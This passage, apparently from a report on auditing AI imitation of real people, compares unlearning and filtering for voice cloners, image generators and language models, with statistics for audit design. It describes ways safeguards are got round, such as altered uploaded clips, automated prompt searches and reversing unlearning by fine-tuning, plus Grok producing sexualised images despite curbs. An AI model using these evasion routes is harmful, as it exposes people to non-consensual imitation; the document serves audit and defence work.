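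The third request took 3.5 hours on two processors, compared with 29 hours for the older method. That is fast enough for the 36-hour deadline in Sonakshi Sinha's case, though working through a queue of requests would soon take longer than that. The study did not test deliberate attempts to recover the voices. It does show that passing a test once is not enough, because the company's next update can undo the result. An auditor should repeat the test for every earlier target whenever the company changes the model.

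### Steering the model as it speaks

Lee, Shin and Lee (2026), in *Erasing Your Voice Before It's Heard*, introduced TruS, which leaves the weights alone and changes the model's internal activity while it generates speech. They used a cloning model called F5-TTS. As it processes a clip, each layer produces a list of numbers. TruS first averages these numbers over clips of 30 other speakers. When someone uploads the target's clip, it measures how the target's numbers differ from the average and takes the direction of that difference, $S$, scaled to length 1. It then reduces the activity $X$ in that direction:

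$$X_{\text{new}}=X-1.2\,(X\cdot S)\,S$$

For example, if the average is (2, 3) and the target's activity is (5, 3), the difference is (3, 0) and $S$ is (1, 0). The calculation subtracts 1.2 × 5 = 6 from the first number, giving (−1, 3). The second number, which might represent the words or the emotion, stays the same. TruS makes this change only at layers and steps selected by how much the target's activity differs from the average.

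TruS needs no training and only one recording of the target. For ten speakers who were not in the training data, it reduced similarity from 0.668 to 0.488, while word errors rose from 2.03% to 3.26%. For ten who were in it, similarity fell from 0.657 to 0.477. In the same experiment, a simpler unlearning method that gave nearly everyone a random voice reduced similarity to 0.106, so TruS appears to leave much of the person's voice in the output. Lee and colleagues measured similarity only with software, so we don't know whether listeners would still recognise the speakers.

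To use TruS, a service must also keep a pool of embeddings for people who have opted out and recognise each upload that belongs to one of them. For other speakers, the researchers reported the original model's scores, which assumes that the service never mistakes one of these speakers for someone in the pool. TruS is therefore a form of suppression and has the same weaknesses as a filter.

Lee and colleagues also tried Teacher-Guided Unlearning on F5-TTS. After 430 hours of training, it reduced similarity only from 0.657 to 0.510, a much weaker result than on VoiceBox. Their version may have been poorly tuned, or the method may suit VoiceBox better. Either way, a developer's success with one cloning model is not good evidence that the same method will work on another.

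### Filters and weight changes on one system

Lertpetchpun, Trachu and colleagues (2026) made the most direct comparison in *Speech Generation Speaker Poisoning*. They tried to stop StyleTTS2, a voice-cloning model, from cloning 1, 15 or 100 speakers from its training data. One component of StyleTTS2 produces a list of numbers describing the speaker's style, and another turns text into speech in that style.

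The comparison included two filters. The similarity filter compares an uploaded clip with every recording of the target speakers. If any comparison scores above 0.86, the filter replaces the clip with a recording of someone else. The ideal filter makes the same replacement but always correctly identifies whether the clip belongs to a target, which no real service could do.

The weight changes retrain only the component that produces the style. In half of the training examples, on average, the researchers replaced an ordinary speaker's clip with a target's but kept the ordinary speaker's style as the goal. In the teacher-guided version, that goal came from a frozen copy of the model. In the encoder-guided version, the researchers measured it directly from a recording. They also tried adding a penalty for outputs that were still close to a speaker in the forget set:

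$$\text{penalty}=\max\left(0,\ \|z-z_{\text{goal}}\|^2-\|z-z_{\text{forget}}\|^2+0.3\right)$$

Here $z$ is the style the model produces. If $z$'s squared distance is 0.5 from the goal and 0.6 from the forgotten speaker, the penalty is 0.5 − 0.6 + 0.3 = 0.2. The penalty falls to zero once the squared distance from the forgotten speaker reaches 0.8.

The results below are for one speaker. Here, AUC measures the separation between the target and ordinary speakers, whom the model should still clone.

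| System | Similarity to the target | Similarity to other speakers | AUC | Word errors with the target's clips |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 0.88 | 0.87 | 0.47 | 2.72% |
| Similarity filter | 0.63 | 0.63 | 0.50 | 2.57% |
| Ideal filter | 0.63 | 0.87 | 0.90 | 2.57% |
| Teacher-guided | 0.77 | 0.85 | 0.71 | 2.62% |
| Encoder-guided | 0.77 | 0.88 | 0.79 | 3.00% |
| Encoder-guided with penalty | 0.48 | 0.87 | 0.95 | 7.86% |

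In the table, the similarity filter reduced resemblance to the target exactly as much as the ideal filter did, but it did the same to everyone else, presumably because it mistook nearly every clip for the target's. This suggests that it protected the target by more or less disabling cloning, although Lertpetchpun and colleagues conclude that it gives little privacy benefit. AUC does not show this protection because it is close to 0.5 both when a system clones everybody and when it clones nobody.

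The threshold is the likely cause. It comes from a code sample on Microsoft's *wavlm base plus sv*, the page for the recognition network, where a comment beside the number reads "the optimal threshold is dataset-dependent". The filter also compared each upload with every recording of the target, and one match was enough, which made false matches even more likely. The experiment therefore shows that an untuned filter can be useless for customers, but not how well a properly tuned one would work, which a company would need to know before choosing between a filter and a weight change.

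The ideal filter, which never lets the model hear the target, has an AUC of only 0.90 because some strangers resemble the target and some clones of ordinary speakers are poor. The penalty reached 0.95, the highest AUC, by making the output less like the target than a random stranger would be. That is more than an order to stop imitating someone requires, and it damaged the speech. Word errors nearly tripled, and naturalness, as estimated by software on a scale from 1 to 5, fell from 4.27 to 3.38. The damage mainly affects people who upload the target's clips, so a court might not object to it.

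Both filters and both weight changes replace the target's voice with another real speaker's. On a public service, a user who asked for Tsuda's voice could get the voice of someone else who never agreed to be cloned either. Refusing the request, or inventing a voice as Kim and colleagues did, would avoid this problem.

### One hundred speakers

Results got much worse as the number of targets grew. For 15 and 100 speakers, the researchers also calculated a worst-case measure called Max-FSSIM. They compared each output made from a target's clip with the other people in the forget set, took the highest similarity, and averaged these values across outputs. This was meant to check that a model doesn't protect one person by imitating another who has also asked for protection.

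| System | AUC, 15 speakers | AUC, 100 speakers | Worst case, 15 speakers | Worst case, 100 speakers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 0.51 | 0.49 | 0.91 | 0.94 |
| Similarity filter | 0.51 | 0.49 | 0.91 | 0.94 |
| Ideal filter | 0.91 | 0.91 | 0.91 | 0.94 |
| Teacher-guided | 0.66 | 0.53 | 0.91 | 0.95 |
| Encoder-guided | 0.77 | 0.57 | 0.91 | 0.94 |
| Encoder-guided with penalty | 0.76 | 0.64 | 0.91 | 0.91 |

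An AUC of 0.64 means that if an auditor picked one output for an ordinary speaker and one for a target, the ordinary speaker's would be the closer match 64% of the time, compared with 50% by chance. That model also got worse at cloning ordinary speakers, with their similarity falling from 0.87 to 0.78. Lertpetchpun and colleagues suggest that the voices are too crowded together, so pushing an output away from one target can push it towards another. Erasing many celebrities from image generators caused similar problems.

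Much of the worst-case score must come from chance resemblance, because the ideal filter also scores 0.91 for 15 speakers and 0.94 for 100, although it uses only the voices of people outside the forget set. Among 99 other people, there is usually someone who sounds fairly similar. The researchers treat the high scores as evidence that the models still leak protected identities, but a fairer measure would be how far each method's score exceeds the ideal filter's. No method exceeded it by more than 0.01.

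The study also tested speakers outside the training data and concluded that they are easier to suppress. The best AUC for one such speaker was 0.99, compared with 0.95 for the speaker from the training data. But the two speakers were not equally difficult to begin with, since the original model had already scored 0.59 for the first and 0.47 for the second. With 15 speakers, the encoder-guided method without the penalty scored almost the same for new voices (0.78) as for familiar ones (0.77). The teacher-guided method did better on new voices, at 0.76 against 0.66. Adding the penalty gave the best AUC for new voices, 0.81, but the word error rate reached 18%.

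Lertpetchpun and colleagues acknowledge that they used only one cloning model and one recognition network, and that they ran no listening tests and made no deliberate attempts to recover the voices. The choice of network can change the conclusion. *No-Shot Text-to-Speech* (2026), which examines how cloning systems handle queer and transgender voices, used three networks to compare clones of two groups of speakers. For the cloning model ZONOS, the first group's clones scored significantly closer to the originals than the second group's on one network, significantly less close on another, and not significantly different on the third.

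The scales differ too. In the StyleTTS2 experiment, strangers average about 0.63, so a score of 0.48 means less resemblance than a random stranger's voice. TruS also left a similarity of about 0.48, but on a scale where largely random voices scored 0.106. Both results would satisfy a court order requiring similarity below 0.5, even though the voice was clearly removed only in the StyleTTS2 experiment.

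### Choosing a remedy for a cloning service

For a service that runs on the company's own computers, a tuned filter that refuses matching clips seems the best first remedy for Tsuda. It is quick to install, and the ideal filter shows that a filter with accurate enough recognition need not damage cloning for other people. Unlearning could add a second barrier when the list is short. For a model that people download, only the weight change from unlearning stays with the file, and 15 minutes of recordings may be enough to reverse it. Neither remedy affects someone who switches to another open-weight cloner.

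A company can also avoid keeping a list by asking for proof of consent before it clones anyone. *Alania-2* (2026) describes a Turkish cloning service that does this for its professional clones. The user has to read a text aloud live, and the service checks that the voice matches the recordings. This protects people who have never heard of the service, and Tsuda wouldn't have to supply recordings of himself. But for the service's instant clones, the user only has to state that the speaker agreed, and an impersonator can lie. Even the live reading may not stop someone who plays the service a clone made with another tool, since clones can score higher than genuine recordings on a similarity check.

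## What testing from outside can show

In a letter of 6 March 2026, lawyers for xAI and the social network X rejected any suggestion that Grok could still make intimate images of real people without their consent. Three days later Offlimits, a Dutch nonprofit that fights online sexual abuse, gave Grok a photograph of a man and got back a sexualised video of him, according to the Amsterdam District Court's *Interim Judgement* (2026). Offlimits needed only black-box access (sending prompts and reading outputs) and one successful attempt to refute the lawyers' claim. Even a hundred failed attempts would not have proved the claim true.

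When an auditor finds no imitations, outside testing can put a number on how rare they are in ordinary use, but not on the claim that nobody can obtain one even by trying. Biometric testers already separate the two. The FIDO Alliance's *FIDO Biometrics Requirements* (2019), an industry standard for systems that recognise fingerprints and other traits, has tests for how often a system accepts the wrong person by chance, and separate criteria for impostors who attack it.

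### A clean sample

Suppose an auditor sends a service *n* independent requests and gets no imitations. If the true rate of imitation is *p*, the chance of this happening is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. The auditor wants the highest rate at which a clean sample would still occur 5% of the time:

$$(1-p)^n=0.05\quad\Rightarrow\quad n\ln(1-p)\approx-3\quad\Rightarrow\quad p\approx\frac{3}{n}$$

The last step works because ln(1 − *p*) is very close to −*p* when *p* is small. After 3,000 clean tests, the auditor can say with 95% confidence that the rate is below 3/3,000, or 1 in 1,000. The model could still produce up to 1,000 imitations per million requests.

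| Clean tests | Upper limit on the rate | Imitations per million requests |
|---|---|---|
| 300 | 1 in 100 | 10,000 |
| 3,000 | 1 in 1,000 | 1,000 |
| 30,000 | 1 in 10,000 | 100 |
| 3,000,000 | 1 in 1,000,000 | 1 |

If the auditor finds one imitation in 3,000 tests, the limit rises to about 1,600 per million, and if two, to about 2,100.

The formula assumes that the auditor recognises every imitation. *Systematic reviews of adverse effects*, a guide for medical researchers, recommends asking how thorough the detection was before interpreting a result of zero. If the auditor's software and judges catch only 90% of imitations, 3,000 tests with no detected imitation give a limit of 3/(0.9 × 3,000), or about 1,100 per million.

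The tests must also be independent. BSI's *BS ISO/IEC 19795-1* (2006), the British edition of an international standard for testing biometric systems, states the same rule with this assumption. An auditor who sends 30 prompts 100 times each gets 3,000 outputs but has tried only 30 requests. If the filter catches all 30, repeating them won't reveal the requests it misses. In the worst case, the 3,000 outputs count as only 30 tests, and the limit is 1 in 10.

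### Prompts that resemble real use

The limit applies only to the kind of request that the auditor sampled. Suppose users send a voice service a million requests a day, and 100 of them ask for Kenjiro Tsuda. A random sample of 3,000 requests would contain 0.3 of these on average, and about three in four such samples would contain none. The auditor would then find no imitations even if the service imitated Tsuda whenever anyone asked.

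A better test would use 3,000 different requests for Tsuda's voice, modelled on what users type and upload. If none produces an imitation, at most about 1 in 1,000 such requests would succeed, or up to one imitation every ten days at 100 requests a day. The auditor would need a separate sample of requests that might produce his voice without asking for him, such as "a deep-voiced anime villain".

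The company's logs are the best source of realistic prompts, but an outside auditor usually sees only what users publish. PPC Land's *Dutch court bans Grok from generating non-consensual nude images* (2026) reports that the Center for Countering Digital Hate, a nonprofit, examined 20,000 of an estimated 4.6 million images that Grok had produced and posted to X over 11 days. It classed 65% as sexualised, which implies about 3 million in total. A sample of this size works well for measuring something so common, but it would probably have missed Samantha Ruth Prabhu if she had appeared in 100 of the 4.6 million images. It also left out images that users kept to themselves.

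Journalists usually write their own prompts, so their results don't show how often ordinary users would get the same kind of output. In Reuters' *Despite new curbs, Elon Musk’s Grok at times produces sexualized images* (2026), nine reporters tested Grok after X had announced restrictions. According to Malwarebytes, Grok produced sexualised images for 45 of their 55 prompts (82%). The reporters had framed the prompts as realistic cases of abuse, so the result is strong evidence that the restrictions didn't work against such requests.

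### Asking more than once

A generative model's output depends partly on chance, so a model that doesn't imitate the person in one answer can still do so when given the same prompt again. Many tests of unlearning make this problem worse by having the language model always choose the most likely next word fragment, so repeating the prompt produces the same answer every time.

Reisizadeh, Ruan and colleagues (2025), in *Leak@k*, instead generated 200 answers to each question. Their measure, leak@k, is the expected score of the most revealing answer among *k* attempts. If each answer either reveals the information or doesn't, and *c* out of *n* answers reveal it, the estimate for one question is

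$$\text{leak@}k=1-\frac{\binom{n-c}{k}}{\binom{n}{k}}$$

The fraction is the chance that none of *k* answers picked at random from the *n* reveals anything. For example, if 2 of 200 answers imitate Asha Bhosle, the chance of getting at least one imitation is 1% for someone who asks once, 10% for someone who asks 10 times, and 75% for someone who asks 100 times.

One of their experiments used a small Llama model that had learned facts about invented authors. The table shows the share of questions for which at least one answer contained the fact the model was supposed to have forgotten.

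| Model | 1 answer | 16 answers | 128 answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 28.8% | 72.3% | 88.6% |
| Retrained without the facts | 16.9% | 44.7% | 62.2% |
| NPO | 20.6% | 55.8% | 74.5% |
| BLUR-NPO, a variant of NPO | 10.9% | 37.3% | 55.2% |
| RULE-GradDiff, the researchers' own method | 0.1% | 1.1% | 4.1% |

Asking each question 128 times made every model appear to leak much more, including the retrained model, which had never seen the facts. Since the authors in the questions are invented, the retrained model must have been guessing, and at least one of its 128 guesses was right on 62% of questions. NPO scored 74.5%, but its real leakage is closer to the 12-point gap between it and the retrained model. BLUR-NPO scored lower than the retrained model. These figures don't fully support Reisizadeh and colleagues' conclusion that current methods provide only an "illusion" of forgetting.

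The result also depended on a setting called top-p, which excludes the least likely word fragments. When it excluded most of them, asking again revealed almost nothing new. An auditor should test with the settings that customers get and, if customers can change them, with the loosest ones too.

In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) used repeated answers to the same prompts to predict failures too rare to appear in a small test. A prompt's elicitation probability is the share of answers to it that show the unwanted behaviour. Small probabilities add up across prompts. If 10,000 users each send a different prompt with an elicitation probability of 1 in 10,000, the chance that at least one user gets an imitation is 1 − 0.9999¹⁰⁰⁰⁰, or 63%.

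Jones and colleagues found that the success rate of the best prompt grows fairly predictably as the number of prompts increases. Each time the number grows tenfold, the negative natural logarithm of that success rate is multiplied by about the same factor. Suppose an auditor tries 1,000 prompts many times each. The best prompt works 1% of the time. The tenth best works 0.1% of the time, which is roughly how often the best of 100 prompts would work. Going from 100 prompts to 1,000 therefore lowers the negative logarithm from 6.9 to 4.6, so the factor is about two thirds.

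| Different prompts tried | Success rate of the best prompt |
|---|---|
| 100 | 0.1% (measured) |
| 1,000 | 1% (measured) |
| 10,000 | 4.6% (forecast) |
| 100,000 | 13% (forecast) |

In the real method, the researchers fitted the trend to the ten best prompts. When they used 900 prompts to forecast the best of 90,000 attempts to get dangerous chemical or biological information, 86% of the forecasts were within a factor of ten of the true value. A factor of ten is a large error for a court that has set a numerical limit, but a company can still learn from the forecast that a filter which looks clean today will probably fail at full scale. In most of the experiments, the researchers also read probabilities directly from the model, whereas an outside auditor would usually have to estimate them from many repeated answers.

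The forecasts assume that future users will write the same kinds of prompts as the tester. Jones and colleagues did not test what happens when users adapt to the model's refusals.

### When someone is trying

A user determined to get Tsuda's voice learns from each refusal and tries what has worked for other people, rather than choosing requests at random. An auditor might send 3,000 misspellings of his name without success, and the next user might succeed at once by uploading a clip from *Jujutsu Kaisen*. The 3/*n* rule would then give an upper bound only on the success rate of similar misspellings.

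Jones and colleagues point out that a program searching for successful attacks can still miss a failure because it looks in the wrong place or stops too early. It can also find failures so rare that no user would encounter them. The attacks on unlearned image and language models succeeded where plain requests had failed, and a later researcher may always find a more effective attack.

An auditor can still report how hard the testers tried, so that readers can compare their effort with what a real attacker might put in. Casper, Ezell and colleagues (2024) argue in *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* that readers need to know an audit's methods and what access the auditors had to interpret it properly. A report on a voice service might contain a table like this one, with invented figures.

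| Type of attack | Attempts | Hours of work | Skill needed | Imitations obtained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Misspellings, nicknames and other scripts | 2,000 | 6 | None | 0 |
| Descriptions of the voice and its famous roles | 1,500 | 25 | Knowledge of the actor's work | 2 |
| Uploaded clips, unaltered | 300 | 5 | None | 0 |
| Uploaded clips with changed pitch or added noise | 900 | 30 | Basic audio editing | 41 |
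| Automated search for prompts | 50,000 | 40 | Machine-learning engineer | 3 |
| Mixing the clip with another speaker's voice | Not tried | – | – | – |

The overall success rate in this table, 46 in 54,700, is meaningless because the automated search supplied most of the attempts. The success rate for someone with basic audio editing skills, about one in 22 attempts, is much more informative. The report should also give the time until the first success for each type of attack. If altering clips worked after 20 minutes, a teenager with free software could probably do it, but most people couldn't imitate Tsuda with a method that took an expert three weeks. The table needs its last row because a reader might otherwise assume that mixing voices had failed.

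The testers should also run the same attacks on a version of the service without the protection, or on another service known to clone Tsuda. If the altered clips don't produce his voice there either, the testers may not know how to attack, and the clips' failure on the protected service is no evidence that the protection works.

Auditors need to record successful attacks as well. When Offlimits told xAI's lawyers that its tests had succeeded, the lawyers asked for details of the account, tool, exact prompts, dates and results. This was reasonable, because a company can't fix or dispute a failure it can't reproduce. But the company could also block those exact prompts and declare the problem solved. To check for this, an auditor could hand over half of the successful prompts and keep the rest. If the first half stops working and the second half doesn't, the company has blocked the auditor's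 examples without stopping the imitation.

### Control identities

Some outputs will resemble the target by chance, just as facts about the invented authors turned up in the retrained model's answers. Medical researchers deal with a similar problem when patients can fall ill without the drug under study. *Real world safety of methoxyflurane analgesia in the emergency setting* describes a plan to follow 1,250 patients who received a painkiller. If none had a liver problem, the true rate would probably be below 2.4 per 1,000. But the researchers expected 16 cases even without the drug, so they added a control group of about the same size.

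An outside auditor rarely has a retrained model for comparison, but can compare the target with control identities, which require only prompts. Some controls are real people who resemble the target but aren't covered by any order, and others are invented. The auditor sends the same prompts for the target and each control, changing only the name and other identifying details. Judges who don't know whom each prompt asked for then say whom they recognise in the outputs.

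Suppose three companies say their image generators have stopped imitating Prabhu. Before the order, each generator drew the right person in about 800 of every 1,000 pictures. The auditor now asks each generator for 1,000 pictures of Prabhu, 1,000 of similar Indian actors and 1,000 of actors who don't exist.

| Request and result | Generator A | Generator B | Generator C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Asked for Prabhu, recognised as Prabhu | 40 | 40 | 5 |
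| Asked for similar actors, recognised as Prabhu | 38 | 5 | 5 |
| Asked for invented actors, recognised as Prabhu | 36 | 4 | 4 |
| Asked for similar actors, recognised as the right actor | 780 | 780 | 150 |

Generators A and B produced the same number of recognisable pictures of Prabhu. But A produces them about as often when nobody asks for her, so its usual picture of an Indian actress probably looks a little like her. B produces them eight times as often when someone does ask, so it still connects her name with her face. C's low score for Prabhu reflects general damage, since the last row shows that it has largely lost the ability to draw any actor.

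The invented actors help because a similar real actor might look like Prabhu. The images of invented actors show what the generator draws when it has learned nothing about the person.

Comparisons need larger samples than simple counts. For A, the difference between 40 and 38 is 2 pictures per 1,000, but with samples of this size the true difference could be from about −15 to +19. A could therefore still be producing up to about 19 pictures per 1,000 because of Prabhu's name. B's difference of 35 is far too large to be due to chance.

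A control explains where a resemblance comes from, but if the legal test is whether the public can identify Prabhu, 40 recognisable pictures from A could breach an order as much as 40 from B. The remedies would differ, since more unlearning of her name wouldn't help A, while a face filter might.

Auditors should choose the controls before testing and keep them secret. Casper and colleagues warn that developers who know the tests can adjust a model's answers to them. Auditors also need to avoid using people the company already protects as controls, which is difficult when the list of protected people is confidential.

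Some tests would cause harm. An auditor who checks whether a service still makes obscene pictures of Prabhu would create more of them if it does. In the Amsterdam case, the companies admitted that they had not tried prompts involving minors because doing so was prohibited, and the court thought this was hard to reconcile with their claim that such prompts could never work. For adults, a company could add a consenting volunteer to its list of protected people, and the auditor could try to get around that protection instead. This would work best for testing requests that use uploaded photographs, because the model learned Prabhu's face in training but wouldn't have learned the volunteer's.

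### Deciding what counts as a failure

No number of passed tests can prove that a service complies with an order forbidding every imitation, though one screenshot of an imitation proves a breach. A large service would almost certainly breach such an order, because even a very accurate filter misses some attempts.

xAI made a similar point in Amsterdam, arguing that it couldn't stop all abuse and shouldn't be penalised for what malicious users did, according to Cyprus Mail's *Dutch court rules against Grok over AI-generated undressing images* (2026). The court imposed the ban anyway, with a penalty of €100,000 a day up to €10 million. As PPC Land reports, it reasoned that the companies would owe nothing if their safeguards worked as well as they said. They had also told the court that it was technically impossible to guarantee full compliance.

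A court could instead set a maximum rate of imitation, and the outcome could then depend on which side has the burden of proof. *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (Cen and Alur, 2024) compares an audit to a statistical test in which the law supplies the starting assumption and the side that wants to overturn it has the burden of proof. Suppose the limit is 1 imitation in 1,000 requests and the auditor runs 3,000 tests. If the company has to prove compliance at 95% confidence, the auditor must find no imitations. If the plaintiff has to prove a breach at the same confidence, the auditor must find at least seven, because a service exactly at the limit would produce seven or more only about 3% of the time. With one to six imitations, neither side can prove its case, so the side with the burden of proof loses.

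More tests narrow this gap. With 30,000 tests, the company could show that its rate was below 1 in 1,000 even if the auditor found 20 imitations. A company that complies therefore has a reason to pay for a larger audit.

In the Amsterdam case, the companies bore most of the burden of proof. The court found that they hadn't shown that their measures worked, whereas Offlimits only had to raise reasonable doubt, which it did with one video. The proceedings were preliminary, and a court might demand more evidence at a full trial.

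The Offlimits video also began with a photograph that the user supplied, so Grok may have known nothing about the man beforehand. *The Amsterdam District Court issued an immediate ban on Grok-generated sexual deepfakes* (Golunova, 2026) reports that the ruling requires the companies to prevent unlawful outputs even though other people write the prompts. Under this approach, a voice clone made from an uploaded clip would count as a failure. Courts elsewhere may disagree, so an order should state whether outputs made from user-supplied material count as failures, and whether ordinary edits do. If a user uploads a real photograph of Prabhu and changes only the background, a face recogniser will report a nearly perfect match, although the service hasn't generated her face.

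### Testing again after each update

A clean sample applies only to the version that the auditor tested. If the company changes the model, the filter or the hidden instructions, the auditor has to restart the count. Results can also shift without an announced change, as Greene and colleagues found when Stability AI suddenly began to block most of their election prompts.

Reuters repeated its test of Grok after five days. Grok produced sexualised images for 29 of 43 prompts (67%), down from 82% in the first round. With so few prompts, the fall could easily be chance, so it is weak evidence that the safeguards had improved. The reporters also sent identical prompts to systems from OpenAI, Google and Meta, which refused them. This makes it harder to argue that Grok's failures were unavoidable.

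Some laws already require repeated audits. Cen and Alur list the EU's AI Act, which requires a new assessment whenever a provider substantially modifies a high-risk system, and a New York City law that requires annual audits of automated hiring tools. An annual audit would miss most changes to a chatbot. For an order against imitation, a short test after every update and a full test after major changes would be more practical. Each test should mix old prompts, which show whether anything has changed, with new ones that the company can't have prepared for.

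A company that can retest its service can cheat by publishing only its best result. A service that imitates the person in 1 of every 1,000 requests on average has a 5% chance of passing a test of 3,000 requests with no imitations. If the company runs that test 14 times, it is more likely than not to pass at least once. Xue, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Reliable Forgetting*, warn that providers may present verification results selectively. The auditor should therefore register each round before it starts and publish every result.

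### The limits of prompts and outputs

Casper and colleagues argue that black-box tests can't give a general understanding of a system, because there are far too many possible inputs to try. Testers have to guess which ones matter, and their guesses shape the results. In the Amsterdam case, the companies said that their new measures covered Grok inside X and on its website, but the court noticed that they hadn't mentioned the separate app. An auditor who tested only the website could have missed a problem in the app. An outsider also can't easily tell whether the company is serving everyone the same model.

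Casper and colleagues also point out that outsiders can't test a filter separately from the model behind it. So if a chatbot refuses every request to speak as Bhosle, that is evidence that it meets the output condition, but not that it meets the ability or data conditions.

Cen and Alur are more favourable to black-box tests and consider them the minimum that every auditor should have. They argue mainly that an output certainly comes from the system itself, whereas code and training data are less conclusive evidence of what the system does. The same test also works after the company has rebuilt the model. They accept that such tests can't reveal a developer's intentions or whether it followed good practice. The two papers disagree less than their titles suggest. For an order about what users receive, outputs are the best evidence, and inspecting the weights would be less direct. For an order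 about the model or its data, outputs can disprove compliance but can't establish it.

Later research supports Casper and colleagues' view that outputs reveal little about a model's history. In *FUMA*, Mou, Deepak and colleagues made each language model unlearn the answer to one question, then tried to identify that question among five candidates. Using GPT-4 to analyze the models' answers, they picked the right question 22.5% of the time, barely better than the 20% expected from guessing. With access to the weights, they were right 99% of the time.

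That 99% is partly due to how they did the unlearning. They had put the changes in a small add-on, and their best method compared the add-on with the rest of the model. A simpler method that also used the weights, but without that comparison, was right only 41% of the time. Unlearning a whole person might also leave clearer signs in a model's answers than unlearning one fact. Even so, an auditor trying to tell whether a company changed its model or only put a filter in front of it will need more than prompts and outputs.

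## What an auditor can establish with inside access

An auditor working inside the company can run the model with its filters switched off. If a chatbot refuses every customer who asks it to speak as Asha Bhosle, but readily imitates her once an engineer removes the filter, the company has only suppressed the imitation. Each additional kind of access lets the auditor answer a different question, and a company may grant some kinds and refuse others.

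| Access | What it adds | What stays uncertain |
|---|---|---|
| Logs and filter settings | Real requests, the filter's history, and the model's behaviour without it | Whether the logs are complete |
| Checkpoints from before and after the change | Whether the model changed, and for whom | Whether the change removed an ability or hid it |
| Weights and internal activity | Traces that don't appear in the outputs | Which data the company trained on |
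| Training records | Which files the company says it used | Whether those files include the person under another name |

### Logs and filter settings

The auditor can use the company's logs to count requests for Kenjiro Tsuda's voice, draw a test sample, and look for possible failures. For example, if a user is refused nine times while rewording a request, then downloads the tenth answer and leaves, the auditor should listen to that answer because it may imitate his voice.

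Many missed imitations probably scored just below the match threshold. If the service blocks clips that score above 0.70 against Tsuda's recordings, and it delivered 400 clips that scored between 0.65 and 0.70, listeners should start with those 400. The history of the settings matters too, because a filter that works well today may have been off for a weekend in March, or may have blocked only clips that scored above 0.85 until the week of the audit.

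To check that the logs are complete, the auditor can send a few hundred requests from ordinary customer accounts and then look for those requests in the logs. The logs hold other people's private conversations, so the auditor should probably search them on the company's premises and take away only counts and relevant extracts.

### A control for the test itself

Models usually predict texts they were trained on better than similar texts they weren't. Membership inference uses this difference to test whether a particular text was in the training data. After unlearning, researchers often use it to compare the deleted texts with texts the model was never trained on, and treat an AUC near 0.5 as a sign that the unlearning worked.

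Gulati and Wunder (2026), in *Deletion You Can Check*, found that this reading can be wrong in both directions. They fine-tuned two small language models on 1,000 texts, then repeated the fine-tuning without 200 of them. The retrained models are a control for the test because they were never fine-tuned on those 200 texts, so a sound comparison with other unseen texts should give an AUC of about 0.5.

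| Texts | Model | AUC after exact retraining |
|---|---|---|
| ArxivMIA (abstracts of scientific papers) | Llama-3.2-1B | 0.474 |
| ArxivMIA | Qwen2.5-1.5B | 0.473 |
| BookMIA (excerpts from books) | Llama-3.2-1B | 0.122 |
| BookMIA | Qwen2.5-1.5B | 0.257 |
| BookMIA, with a corrected comparison group | Qwen2.5-1.5B | 0.523 |

With an AUC of 0.257, the score separated the two groups in about 74% of pairs, so an auditor relying on it would have accused an honest company of keeping the deleted books. The error came from the comparison group. BookMIA's two groups come from different pools of books, and the 800 texts that stayed in the fine-tuning came from the same pool as the 200 deleted ones. Training on those 800 presumably made the whole pool more familiar to the model. When Gulati and Wunder used unused texts from the same pool for comparison, the AUC moved to 0.523, which is near chance.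 They made this correction after seeing the problem and tried it on only one model, so it is weaker evidence about BookMIA in general than about this case.

An auditor could easily make the same mistake with a newspaper columnist. If a company fine-tunes a model on her newspaper's archive, her deleted articles may look more familiar than another newspaper's articles even after the model is honestly retrained without them, because it has learned the house style. Articles of hers that the company never had would make a better comparison, but there may be few of them, and if they are all recent, their subjects will differ too.

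Gulati and Wunder's audit accepts a comparison only if exact retraining scores between 0.45 and 0.55 on it. An unlearned model must then score in the same range, and pass two further tests. One of these measures how far the model moved towards the retrained one:

$$\text{shift}(P)=\frac{L_{\text{unlearned}}(P)-L_{\text{original}}(P)}{L_{\text{retrained}}(F)-L_{\text{original}}(F)}$$

Here $L$ is the model's average prediction error, $F$ is the forget set, and $P$ is the set of texts the auditor is checking. The shift must be at least 0.5 on the forget set and between −0.2 and 0.2 on the retain set. Suppose the error on the columnist's articles is 2.0 in the original model, 2.4 in the retrained one and 2.3 in the unlearned one. Their shift is 0.3/0.4, or 0.75. If the error on other people's articles rises from 2.0 to 2.05, their shift is 0.05/0.4, or 0.125, so the model passes.

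The last test limits damage to the model by allowing perplexity, a measure of how badly it predicts text, to rise by at most 10% on both the retained texts and texts outside the fine-tuning data. In the example, perplexity rises by about 5% on the retained texts, since $e^{0.05}$ is about 1.05.

Gulati and Wunder tried approximate unlearning in only one valid comparison, which used the scientific abstracts and Llama. Exact retraining passed every test there in all three runs, while none of the configurations of the three approximate methods passed them all. The three methods were gradient ascent combined with ordinary training on the retain set, a version of NPO, and SCRUB, which trains a copy to agree with the original model on retained texts and disagree on deleted ones. Gradient ascent changed the model too little at weak settings and ruined it at strong ones. At four of the seven strengths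 in one series, an auditor who checked only membership would have accepted the result, because the average membership score was close enough to chance to pass, but perplexity on the retained texts rose on average to between about 13 times and about 49 million times its earlier level.

Averages also hid failures. At one setting, the average over three runs met the limits for shift and damage, but only one of the three models met both, and none passed the membership test. The auditor therefore has to test the particular model that customers use. Routine maintenance can also look like slight forgetting. An update with 200 new texts and no deletions produced a shift of 0.13 on the abstracts and 0.06 on the books.

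The models were small, and the thresholds were practical choices. A more important limit for an order against imitation is that the audit tests whether a model behaves as if certain records were missing from its fine-tuning, not whether its output resembles a person. It therefore can't detect a voice cloner that copies Tsuda from an uploaded clip.

### Comparing the model before and after

Tiwary, Srivastava and Prathosh (2026), in *Widen the Gap, Hide the Gap*, ask what evidence of deletion a company could offer the person who requested it. Their answer is a gap statistic, which compares how probable the original model and the unlearned model find the same answer:

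$$G(x,y)=\frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T}\Big[\log p_{\text{original}}(y_t)-\log p_{\text{unlearned}}(y_t)\Big]$$

The answer $y$ to question $x$ has $T$ word fragments, and each fragment's probability is conditional on the question and the earlier fragments. If the original model gives two fragments probabilities of 0.5 and 0.4, and the unlearned model gives them 0.05 and 0.04, each logarithm differs by 2.3 and the gap is 2.3. For a person whose data the company kept, the gap should be near 0. Tiwary and colleagues call a method auditable if the gap separates the forget set from the retain set.

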